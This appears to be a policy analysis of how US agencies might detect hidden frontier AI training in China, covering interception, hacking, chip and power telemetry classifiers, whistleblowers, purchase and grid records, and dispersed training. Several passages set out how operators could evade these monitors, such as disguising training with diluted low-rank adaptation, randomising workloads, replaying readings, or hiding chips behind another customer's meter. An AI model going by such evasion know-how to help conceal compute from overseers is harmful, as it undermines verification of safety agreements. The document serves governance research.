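Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show whether it is training a model or serving customers. American agencies might find out by intercepting the developer's communications or breaking into its computers. Interception is part of signals intelligence, which covers communications and other electronic emissions and is mainly the NSA's job. Signals intercepted from outside a site would probably yield only scattered clues about a training run. Access to the developer's computers could establish whether a model is being trained, but the agencies could not count on getting in.

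Researchers have also found ways to recognise training from a chip's power use and other measurements. These methods work well in published tests, but nearly all need equipment or trusted software inside the data centre, which a state that refuses to halt would not allow.

### Staff messages and orders

Hundreds of people work on a large training run, and they have to communicate. An intercepted email might reveal a start date, a shortage of chips or a model that has stopped improving. Orders for electrical transformers and cooling equipment could help analysts estimate the size of a site before builders finish it. Phone records might show that a group of researchers had moved to a remote town, even if analysts could not read their messages.

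*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that agencies could watch a rival's AI researchers for changes in behaviour that point to a secret project. In 1942, for example, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed that they were working on a bomb. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by Aaron Scher of MIRI, argues that AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips.

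Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, and published in 2014 show that the NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters. The leaks also describe the NSA tapping undersea cables and intercepting shipments of network equipment to install its own devices. It seems reasonable to infer that the agency has also tried to break into Chinese AI developers' computers. Nobody outside government knows whether it has succeeded, and Chinese organisations have had more than a decade since the leaks to improve their security.

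Published proposals for verifying AI agreements contain little about intercepted signals or computer access. Koopmanschap and Barten found that only two of the eight proposals they compared included cyber or signals intelligence as a way to find hidden computing capacity. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, listed five methods that a country can use without another's permission, and signals intelligence was not among them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists surveillance of communications but adds little except that states already use it. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think that intelligence agencies could work without the other side's cooperation but call their effectiveness "unclear". This may reflect secrecy more than the methods themselves, since researchers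 without security clearances cannot test them.

### Traffic and emissions

Developers encrypt important data so that only someone with the key can read it. An agency that taps a cable can still record how much data passes, when, and between which addresses, which the network needs to deliver it. A careful developer can obscure these patterns by sending dummy data or relaying traffic through other places. The administration reportedly asked American laboratories to pause codebreaking research. If that research ever succeeded, agencies might also be able to read some of the contents, at least until China changed its encryption.

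A training run inside one building sends very little outside, because its chips exchange data over cables that never leave the site. Only the training data has to come in and the finished model has to go out. Suppose a developer trains on 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of about four bytes each, or 80 terabytes of text. That would fit on a handful of hard drives. If the developer sent it over the internet throughout a 100-day run instead, the average rate would be

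80 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte / 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 74 million bits per second,

which is slower than many home internet connections. A single link between servers inside a modern data centre can carry 400 billion bits per second, more than 5,000 times as much. A finished model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, and an ordinary commercial line could send it in under half an hour. Training on video would take much more data, but the developer could still deliver it by truck.

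A data centre that serves the public exchanges data with huge numbers of outside addresses all day. A site that drew a lot of power but had hardly any outside traffic would probably not be serving the public. This might be a useful clue alongside satellite images of running fans, but it would not prove that the site was training a model. Scientific simulations and a company's internal use of finished models could produce just as little traffic. The operator could also fake customer traffic.

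When a developer divides a training run among several sites, the sites have to exchange model updates, but newer methods could cut this traffic to less than 100 megabits per second per site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says that the volume of data and the addresses involved might reveal a run divided among cloud providers, but that this would be difficult unless the providers shared information. In one run over the internet, the computers exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could wait longer between exchanges to hide the pattern.

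*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) compares six ways to catch such runs. It rates monitoring by internet service providers "very low" in effectiveness against both states and private groups, and recommends against it. A foreign agency would usually be in a worse position than those providers, because it would have to tap the right cables, and traffic between two Chinese sites might never leave Chinese networks.

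Electronic equipment also gives off radio waves and magnetic fields. In a 2022 experiment, researchers worked out the structure of a neural network, the type of program behind modern AI, from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. An agency may have much better sensors, but it would have to pick out one job's signals among those of tens of thousands of chips, from outside the fence and through walls and metal racks. Nobody appears to have published a demonstration of this at a large data centre.

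### How training differs from inference

To train a language model, a chip repeats three steps. In the forward pass, the model processes text and predicts what comes next. In the backward pass, the chip works out how much each weight contributed to the errors. It then updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

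An outsider who knew only a site's total energy use could not apply that ratio, because the site might be serving three times as much text. Differences in timing are more useful. In most large training runs, the chips compute together and then pause about once a second to exchange results. Power use falls by around 30% during each pause. When a model serves customers, requests arrive at irregular times and the software keeps regrouping them, so power use usually has no steady rhythm.

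Training also typically needs several times as much memory as inference with the same model, because it has to store extra numbers for every weight. Updating the weights keeps a chip's memory busy but requires little computation, so the chip briefly draws less power. The two parts of inference also look different. Reading a user's prompt requires a lot of computation, while the speed of writing the answer depends mostly on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory.

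Workload classification relies on these differences. A researcher records many known jobs, trains a program on the recordings and tests it on jobs it was not trained on.

### Readings from the chip itself

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier to distinguish training from other work using nine readings from Nvidia's own software, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. The classifier, a random forest, combines the predictions of hundreds of simple decision trees. It was 98.2% accurate and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training.

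At a 3% false alarm rate, a site with 100,000 chips doing only permitted work would have about 3,000 that looked suspicious at any moment. Inspectors could reduce that number by watching each chip for longer, but only if the errors were fairly random. If one unusual type of inference caused most of them, inspectors who watched for longer would keep flagging the same chips.

Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds trying to fool their own classifier. They disguised training as other work, for instance by lowering the chip's speed or mixing in inference, then retrained the classifier and tested it on disguises it had not seen. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of attempts spread across several chips. The most successful disguises were those designed with full knowledge of the previous classifier. After retraining on similar attacks, the classifier caught between 43% and 87% of these.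 It caught the fewest when the evader used diluted low-rank adaptation, which updates only a small set of added weights and hides the updates among a lot of inference.

All these results assume the readings are genuine, but a data centre's owner controls the software that reports them and could replay old readings from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say monitored chips would need hardware that prevents tampering, signs each reading and checks the monitoring software. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes tests that do not rely on the chip's own counters, such as timing specified calculations, but the tests still have to run on the owner's machine.

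### Power measurements from outside the chip

Readings from the inspectors' own sensor are much harder to fake. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

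The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time without having seen that type of disguise before. It caught the fourth, diluted low-rank adaptation, 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the brief power dip when the weights change raised this to at least 98%.

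Gargiulo and Kulp needed examples of training to build their classifier. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the work that an operator says a chip is doing and flagged anything that looked different. On one H200, this method caught at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training, usually within seconds of the training starting. It raised one false alarm in nearly nine hours of permitted work.

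However, the operator could defeat the method by secretly training during the original recording. When Kimpson added 18 periods of training to the 340 periods of permitted work used to set the alarm level, the monitor stopped detecting the best-hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would need to supervise the recording and repeat it whenever the operator introduced a new kind of work. Kimpson also tested only one small model on one chip, while a commercial data centre may run dozens of models under changing demand.

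Inspectors could measure the power supply of the whole site instead of putting a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that searches the site's power use for training's rhythm of about one cycle a second, and follows the rhythm if it speeds up or slows down. In five-minute samples, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of samples without a main training run. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Ordinary electricity meters typically record use about every 15 minutes, so they would miss the rhythm.

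They also tested ways to hide the rhythm. The best method was to randomly vary the amount of work between updates. This hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but over a full day the program still caught 87% of the runs. In small experiments, training this way took 93% more computation to get equally good results. A company would find that very expensive, but a government that badly wanted the model might accept it.

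All the power data came from a simulation, because operators do not publish measurements from real sites. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), nobody had published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power as of April. Kimpson and colleagues have since published one, but only for simulated inference of their own design. On a real site, large batches of inference might produce a power rhythm similar to that of training. Batteries between the chips and the meter could also smooth out training's rhythm, and some operators may install them anyway to protect the electricity grid.

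Power use is a poor guide to how much computation a site has done. Wasil and colleagues suggested that analysts could convert a data centre's energy use into an approximate number of FLOP. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined how well this works when the operator is cheating. The total energy is

E = r_d × C_d + r_h × C_h + E_0,

where C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are the energy that each operation takes, and E_0 covers everything else. An inspector knows E and C_d and wants C_h. But the operator can change the energy per operation, for example by using less precise arithmetic or numbers that are easy to multiply. On the chips they measured, a declared operation could take anywhere from 1.1 to 2.2 trillionths of a joule. An operator could run the declared work cheaply, claim that it was expensive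 and spend the difference on hidden work.

In their experiments, an operator could hide computation equal to at least 41% of a chip's capacity, and their worst-case limit was 116%. The limit can exceed 100% because less precise arithmetic runs faster. With many extra checks and assumptions, including that inspectors could rerun the declared work and knew the chip's clock speed, the limit fell to 5.9%. That may still be too much. If the same figure applied to a site with 100,000 H100s, the operator could hide up to

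0.059 × 100,000 × 10^15 × 31,500,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP

in a year, about half the size of the largest runs of 2025.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Most of these experiments compare inference with ordinary training, in which a model learns from existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model learns by attempting tasks, and those attempts are inference, which the developer can run on separate chips. Suppose a company trains a model this way on 100,000 chips, and the attempts take 80% of the computation. Then 80,000 chips would run only inference, and a perfect classifier would correctly label them as inference chips. An inspector who counted only the 20,000 chips that update the weights would underestimate the size of the training run by a factor of five.

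In the closest published tests, researchers mixed training updates with inference on the same chip. Rahman and Tajdari used 2 to 20 times as much inference as training. Their classifier from the previous round caught only about half of the disguised training in this round, but retraining raised that to between 87% and 100%. Gargiulo and Kulp caught nearly all the training they diluted with inference, except low-rank training. These results suggest that a developer gains little by mixing the two on one chip, but they don't cover a developer who runs them on separate chips. Kimpson's method probably wouldn't help in that case either, because generating attempts could look just like the inference the operator had declared.

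A meter for the whole site might still record a weaker rhythm from the chips that update the weights. Kimpson and colleagues looked only for training in which the chips work in step, but in reinforcement learning developers often let the updating chips and the rest each run at their own pace. Rahman adds that reinforcement learning is easier to spread over several sites than the first stage of training, so the updating chips might be at a different site from the rest.

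How the site uses its model would be better evidence of whether it is doing reinforcement learning or serving customers. A company serving customers may keep the same weights for weeks, but reinforcement learning repeatedly sends new weights to the inference chips and sends the model's outputs to a scoring program instead of to users. Someone with access to the site's internal network or logs could check for both signs, though they would need the key to read any encrypted network data.

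### Which methods work against a state that refuses?

The table compares the methods by the access they need.

| Method | Access needed | Would it work without the state's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting messages and orders | Phones, email systems or networks that staff and suppliers use | Possibly, but it depends on luck and on how careful they are |
| Monitoring outside traffic | Taps on the right cables | Yes, but it gives only weak clues |
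| Readings from the chips | Monitoring software and tamper-proof hardware | Only if an agency can steal genuine readings |
| Probes on the chips' power cables | Sensors inside the servers | No, short of a covert operation |
| Fast power meter for the site | A secure meter on the power supply | Only if an agency can steal suitable readings |
| Recording all data that enters or leaves | Devices on every cable into the site | No |
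| Breaking into the developer's computers | A way past its security | Yes, for as long as the access lasts |

Some methods require a lot of cooperation from the owner. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent technical papers describes a proposal to record all data. The owner would let inspectors fit a device to every cable and would later resend data on request, so that the inspectors could check it against stored digital fingerprints.

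Breaking into the developer's computers is the only method in the table that could both identify a training run and work without the state's cooperation. It would also make workload classification mostly unnecessary, because an intruder could read the same scheduling logs that inspectors would check at an American site. The training logs would show how quickly the model was improving, which no satellite or power meter can measure.

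Classification could still help an intruder with more limited access. Operators usually collect readings from thousands of chips in a central database to spot faults. An agency that copied this database could run a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's on it, and an operator who did not suspect the theft would have no reason to falsify the readings. Stolen data from the site's power equipment might also work if it included several readings a second. Nobody has published a test of either approach.

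A state that expected American interception and hacking could make both much harder. It could disconnect the training cluster from outside networks, carry data in by hand and forbid staff to bring phones. If it discovered an intruder, it could plant false logs before shutting the intruder out. AI models that are good at finding software flaws will presumably help American hackers, but defenders can use similar models to find the same flaws first.

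With excellent access to one developer, the agency might prove that a particular run was under way, but it could not show that every run in China had stopped, because that access would not reveal projects elsewhere. Washington would also have to decide whether to disclose what it knew. If it confronted Beijing with stolen logs, Chinese investigators could work out their source, and the agency might lose its access while the run continued.

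## What can insiders, purchases and electricity records reveal?

An agency that can't break into a developer's computers may still be able to recruit someone who works there, or trace the project's purchases and electricity use. An insider can reveal things that no satellite can show, such as what a model is for and how far the project has got. But agencies can't count on an insider coming forward, least of all in China. Purchase records can show that someone has bought chips, but rarely how they are being used. Electricity records can reveal surprisingly small sites, but only if a government can get them from the utilities.

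### How many people would know?

A frontier training run needs far more people than the researchers who design it. Builders, electricians and cooling contractors prepare the site, and suppliers deliver servers and transformers. Once the chips are running, technicians replace failed parts. Wasil and colleagues add local residents to the list of possible informants. Most of these people would know only a little. An electrician might know that a new building needs 200 MW but not what it is for.

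Suppose n people know enough to expose the project, and each has a probability p of doing so within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 300 people know about the project and each has a 1% chance of exposing it within a year, the chance of exposure that year is 95%. That chance falls to 26% if each person's chance is only 0.1%, or if only 30 people know and each person's chance stays at 1%.

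In practice, people do not decide independently whether to talk. A security service that vets the staff, watches their phones and threatens their families makes all of them less likely to do so. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear because it depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. If AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will know about any secret training.

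### Spies, defectors and whistleblowers

A recruited source stays in the project and reports in secret, so an agency can ask follow-up questions and learn how training is going. A defector leaves, so what they know soon goes out of date. A whistleblower comes forward without being recruited, usually because they think the project is wrong.

Insiders, purchases and electricity records have all exposed secret weapons programmes, but often late or unreliably. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear weapons plant, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper in 1986, roughly two decades after Israel is thought to have built its first bomb. Israeli agents kidnapped him, and he spent 18 years in prison. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, which the United States cited in its case for invading Iraq in 2003. An agency would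 need more than one person's story before it confronted China. It might also have few informants there, since China reportedly killed or imprisoned about 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 87% seemed to have moral motives. Money was among the motives in 27% of cases, though rewards were rarely available. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four received death threats.

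Moral motives could lead insiders to report a secret training run. Scher and colleagues point out that people working on one may themselves be afraid of superintelligence. They expect whistleblowers to be most useful in places that other intelligence methods can't reach, such as military bases.

At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. That may be fast enough for a long-running fraud, but a training run could be over in 100 days. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, and in a secret government project such a report would warn the people running it.

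These figures probably make whistleblowing look more common and more effective than it is. In every case in the sample, somebody spoke up and succeeded, and 73% of the cases were in the United States. Beri and Baker acknowledge both problems. We therefore can't estimate p, the chance that a given insider talks, from their data, and we can learn very little from it about China.

Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but gives them a low rating against states, partly because one country's programme cannot easily reach insiders in another country's government projects. This seems right, since an American engineer can phone a lawyer, stay anonymous and expect a court's protection, while a Chinese engineer at a closed military site might have no safe way to contact anyone. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could regularly interview staff in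 person instead, but that requires the state's permission.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes guaranteeing whistleblowers asylum and giving them reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. It rates such a programme as highly feasible and estimates that it would take less than a year to set up. Those judgements may be right about the office that receives the reports, but they seem optimistic about getting insiders to send them.

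Chinese whistleblowers would be in a worse position under a unilateral US halt than under a treaty. Under a treaty, they would be reporting that officials had broken their own government's promise. Without one, the project would be legal in China, and telling the Americans about it would be espionage, which can carry the death penalty there. Scher and colleagues worry that rewards for whistleblowers might look like paying people to defect on their own countries, which would be a fair description of rewards offered during a unilateral halt.

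### Rewards for reporting smuggled chips

Congress has been considering rewards for a related purpose, catching people who export chips illegally. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would set up a whistleblower programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026 (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A House committee had advanced its own version in April (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The bill was still waiting for a House vote in June, and no vote had been reported by early December.

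According to IAPS's *Issue Brief* on the bill, anyone whose original information led to penalties of more than $1 million could receive 10% to 30% of the fine. They could report anonymously, and foreigners would be eligible, which matters because most violations happen abroad. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, and would have to investigate if it was. The fines would pay for the programme.

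Rewards for informants could be very large, because BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale. Some people come forward even without a reward. In March 2025, after an anonymous tip, Singapore authorities arrested three people accused of smuggling $390 million of AI servers. That sum would buy servers containing perhaps 8,000 H100s.

The programme would work best against large companies with business in the United States. IAPS acknowledges that BIS may struggle to collect fines from small resellers in Singapore or Malaysia, in which case the whistleblower gets nothing. A secret training project run by the Chinese government would pay no fine, so an informant would have no money to take a 30% share of. To attract informants from such a project, Congress would have to offer fixed payments from public money. The State Department already does this for information about terrorists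 and foreign hackers through its Rewards for Justice programme.

The bill also covers only breaches of export law. An informant who knew about a frontier training run on Huawei chips, or on legally bought American chips, would have no violation to report.

### What a large purchase leaves behind

The chips for a run on 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion. On Rahman's estimates, putting the chips into servers raises the cost by 64%, and connecting the servers into a cluster adds another 23% on top:

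$3 billion × 1.64 × 1.23 ≈ $6 billion.

Few buyers can pay that much without borrowing, so the purchase will leave records of loans as well as bank transfers, invoices and insurance policies. Shipping the servers across a border also creates customs declarations and freight records. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so the whole order would weigh more than 1,600 tonnes.

Developers have to buy chips before they start training, so purchase records can reveal a project early. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments could require banks to report large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, then compare the reports with customs data. If a region imported far more chips than its known data centres needed, officials would have a reason to look for unknown ones. American banks already have to report suspicious transactions. In the early 2010s, one bank's report led investigators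 to an international bribery scheme, and authorities seized more than $100 million.

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme is a model for tracking the goods themselves. Its officials check on foreign buyers of American weapons before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. Checks after delivery would be the most useful for chips, because a buyer can seem legitimate until the chips go missing.

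Shell companies make all this harder by hiding who is behind a purchase. If a developer split its $3 billion order among 60 of them, each would spend $50 million on about 1,700 chips, which could pass for a purchase by a small cloud company. Investigators can look for shared directors, addresses and shipping agents, but this takes time and often needs help from foreign governments.

Front companies obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC processors for Huawei's chips while Huawei was under American sanctions, and IAPS says that only an independent firm's teardown exposed the scheme. Neither TSMC nor BIS noticed in time, even though TSMC is a close American partner and faced a fine that could reach $1 billion. Together with the evidence from smuggling, this suggests that purchase records will leave a lot undetected even when the seller is friendly.

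A state-owned project could avoid leaving most of the trail that purchases create. It could buy chips from Huawei with a yuan loan from a state bank, without involving any foreign bank or customs officer. Or the government could take over chips that Chinese companies had bought openly years before, leaving no new purchase to find. American agencies might still notice imports of foreign memory or chipmaking equipment, but these would be evidence of Chinese chip production in general, not of a particular training run.

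Even when sales records identify a chip's owner, they may not show where the chip is, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. Within the United States, knowing the owner is enough, because the government can order the owner to disclose the chip's location. If the owner is a Chinese state company, an agency would still have to find the site by other means.

### How electricity records expose small sites

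Parshall asks how small a hidden site the United States could find on its own territory by using the electricity grid. The smallest site in the analysis has 16 H100s, the registration threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty. With cooling, it would draw about 26 kW around the clock, as much as 20 average American homes. An ordinary house is an unlikely hiding place because the small transformer that serves a few homes might not be able to supply that much power, and the house would need extra air conditioning even in winter. The search can therefore concentrate on commercial and industrial customers.

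Many businesses use 26 kW, but few use it so steadily. Engineers measure steadiness by the load factor:

load factor = average power / peak power.

An office that averages 26 kW and peaks at 52 kW on a weekday afternoon has a load factor (average power divided by peak power) of 0.5, which is typical for a business. A site that trains day and night has a load factor close to 1. The operator could imitate an office by switching the chips off at night, but would then need about twice as many chips to finish training in the same time.

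Of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, about 943,000 draw more than 25 kW on average. Parshall then looked at measurements from 796 buildings that draw at least 50 kW on average, and only six (0.8%) had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share held for all 943,000, about 7,000 buildings would remain suspect, few enough for inspectors to visit them all within a year.

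That figure could easily be several times too low. Most of the 796 buildings belong to universities and public bodies, which keep regular hours. Koopmanschap and Barten note that telephone exchanges, cold stores and supermarkets full of refrigerators use power steadily, and conclude that a load of 100 kW would not stand out among millions of ordinary customers. If 5% of the larger buildings had such a steady load, inspectors would have 47,000 to check. They could still do that over two years, but the search would no longer be cheap.

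Utilities already look for hidden loads smaller than this. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of homes whose use averaged more than about 3.8 kW, because the occupants might be growing cannabis. Between 2021 and 2025, Malaysia's national utility detected more than 5,000 power thefts through smart meters, which report use automatically, often at least hourly. But nearly all the cases that Parshall collected involved stolen power or a business running on a household tariff, so the utility had its own reason to look. It would have no such reason with a training site that paid its bills at the commercial rate, and would investigate only if a regulator told it to.

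### Stolen power in British Columbia

An operator could also bypass the meter altogether. Utilities find stolen power by energy balancing, which compares the electricity sent down a line with the electricity that customers on that line pay for:

E_hidden = E_line − E_customers − E_losses.

The losses are the few percent of the electricity that the wires and transformers turn into heat. If the answer is well above zero, someone on the line is probably taking power without paying. The method can't find a site that pays its bill, because that site's use is included in both E_line and E_customers.

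BC Hydro, the main utility in British Columbia, used this method against cannabis growers. By the early 2010s, the growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates from police records of their lamps that there were about 4,000 sites, each drawing roughly as much power as 16 H100s with their cooling. BC Hydro installed smart meters and compared their readings with those from about 9,000 points on its lines. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

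The BC Hydro case is strong evidence that a utility can find thousands of small hidden loads, but weaker evidence that energy balancing in particular can find them. Theft had been falling since 2012, and BC Hydro began adding the line readings only in late 2014. Most of the early reduction came from the smart meters and from analysis of individual meters and transformers. BC Hydro attributes the 80% reduction to the whole programme.

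The same figures show how much a utility can miss. Before the programme, the stolen electricity averaged 97 MW, enough to run about 60,000 H100s with cooling. An 80% cut left about 19 MW, enough for 12,000. If those 12,000 chips worked together efficiently, they could complete a run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 8-bit precision, close to the largest runs of 2025. The cut was a great success for BC Hydro, but a government trying to stop every frontier run could not accept the same result.

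A utility can also watch for the moment when a site switches on. At night, a sudden rise of 26 kW is often clear on the line leaving a substation. During the day, ordinary customers cause jumps of 30 to 53 kW, which can hide such a rise. The United States has about 200,000 of these lines. One false alarm a day on each line would produce six million false alarms a month, so this method needs much more work before anyone could use it nationwide.

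### Chips behind a larger customer's meter

The best hiding place is probably inside another business. A 16-chip site in a large factory would share the factory's meter and bill, and neither the load factor nor the energy balance would reveal it. Parshall assumes that the utility would notice if the chips added more than a fifth to the host's normal electricity use, so the host must average at least 128 kW to hide them. About 235,000 American sites use that much.

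That is too many to search completely, but inspectors need to find only one site to discover that someone is breaking the rules. Let N be the number of possible hosts, S the number that really contain chips, and g the chance that inspectors want of finding at least one. If they choose hosts at random, the number of visits they need is

k = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)].

A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over 16-chip sites would need about 131 of them to finish in two years. For a 95% chance of finding one,

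k = 235,000 × [1 − 0.05^(1/131)] ≈ 5,300 visits,

or about 2,650 a year. Inspectors would need more visits if they did not know how big the hidden sites were, because they would have to search for every size at once. The table gives Parshall's estimates for three sizes of run.

| Training run (FLOP) | 16-chip sites needed | Visits a year if inspectors know the size of the sites | Visits a year if they do not |
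|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,600 | 6,700 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety in the United States, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Even the hardest case in the table would require a number of the same order. Larger runs take fewer visits to detect, because the developer has to use more sites. Finishing sooner would not help the developer much, because a run that took six months instead of two years would give inspectors a quarter of the time but need about four times as many sites.

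These estimates assume that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips. If inspectors missed them half the time, perhaps because the operator had disguised the servers, they would generally need twice as many visits. Even a successful search would find only one of the 131 sites. To stop the run, investigators would have to trace the others through payments, network connections or a cooperative suspect.

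Employees make this kind of concealment riskier. Each host has to agree to take the chips, and Parshall expects a 16-chip site to need a technician's visit about once a year. If two people at each of the 131 hosts knew about the chips, and each had a 1% chance of reporting them within a year, the earlier formula gives a 93% chance of exposure.

How high the chance of detection must be depends on what the developer stands to gain. A rational developer will cheat if

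P(caught) < gain / (gain + penalty).

If the gain from cheating is nine times as large as the penalty, even an 89% chance of being caught will not deter a violator. A company that expected to build superintelligence might value it far above any fine, so the threat of prison for its executives would probably deter the company better than a fine would. A foreign government would face no penalty under American law.

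### Why this would not work in China

Grid monitoring needs a utility that reports its data honestly and inspectors who can enter suspicious buildings. The United States could arrange both at home. About 85% of its commercial meters are already smart meters, and courts give businesses less protection against searches than they give households. Other countries could do the same under an agreed halt. In China, state companies own the grid, and American inspectors have no right to enter.

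Wasil and colleagues mention that an agency could obtain grid data through espionage. With a stolen copy of China's meter readings, analysts could look for large customers with a suspiciously steady load and ask for satellite images of the sites. But they could not use the random inspections that Parshall relies on to find chips behind another customer's meter. And if the Chinese government ran the project, it could tell the utility to omit the site from its records or invent a factory to explain the load.

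A project could also generate its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a fairly straightforward way to hide a project of any size from a utility, and Parshall's analysis leaves it out. A large site would still need fuel and give off heat, so satellites might detect it. If the developer put its chips inside an existing power station, though, both would seem normal. American power stations have to report how much electricity they generate each month, which would make the missing electricity easier to spot. In China, an American agency would have to steal the equivalent figures and rely on them being accurate.

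China's experience with bitcoin suggests that even a government with full access to the grid can struggle to find hidden computing. In the summer of 2021, Chinese provinces ordered bitcoin miners to shut down, and in Sichuan the state utility identified 26 projects for closure. Researchers at Cambridge found almost no mining in China that August, but by September the country again had 22% of the world's mining, which they took as a sign of underground mining. Beijing did not order a nationwide search for abnormal electricity use until that month, so this was not a full test of grid monitoring. Bitcoin machines are also easier to scatter than a training cluster, because they hardly need to communicate with each other.

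## Could training be spread over many small sites to avoid detection?

A developer could hide a training run from satellites by dividing it among many small sites. Engineers have already trained mid-sized models this way over the internet. Dispersal is a serious problem for anyone trying to stop runs as large as the biggest of 2025. It is less of a problem for runs 30 times larger, because a divided run usually needs more chips than one in a single place, and a run of that size would take a huge share of China's chips.

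### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers usually train a model on many chips by data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the training data. After every batch, each group calculates a gradient, which lists how much to raise or lower each weight. The groups average their gradients and all make the same change, so the copies stay identical.

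A gradient has one number for every weight, so it is as large as the model itself. That is manageable inside a data centre but hopeless over a home internet connection, as an example in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) makes clear. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, which works out at about 235,000 updates. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second (Mbps). At 32 bits per number, sending one gradient and receiving the average would take

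2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 / (60 × 10^6) ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or a little over eight days. All 235,000 exchanges would take more than 5,000 years.

### How developers reduce the traffic

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. It lets each site work alone for a long time between exchanges:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
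2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for H steps and arrives at slightly different weights, θ_m for site m.
3. Each site sends the difference between its old and new weights.
4. A coordinator averages the differences from all M sites: Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θ_m).
5. The coordinator uses Δ to update the shared weights, sends them to every site, and the cycle starts again.

In the last step, the coordinator also carries over some of the direction of earlier updates. This gives much better models than simply averaging the weights.

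With H = 500, the sites exchange data 500 times less often, and the DiLoCo paper found only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of sites, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and averaging them produces a model that differs somewhat from the one each was approaching. According to Epoch AI, a developer using eight sites instead of one needs 1.5 times as much computation to get an equally good model. If every further eightfold increase in sites multiplies the computation needed by 1.5 again, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much as one.

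Developers can also compress each update. In Covenant-72B, a 2026 project, each site divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. It used 2 bits for the value of each number and 12 bits for its position, instead of the usual 32 bits. The update therefore shrank by a factor of

(4,096 / 64) × 32 / (2 + 12) ≈ 146.

The site saved whatever it left out and added it to later updates, so little information was permanently lost. Covenant-72B used 30 steps between exchanges. With the same settings, the communication time in the DeepSeek example would fall from over 5,000 years to about 15 months.

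A later version of the method, Streaming DiLoCo, avoids much of the remaining delay by dividing the weights into fragments and exchanging them one at a time while the chips continue training.

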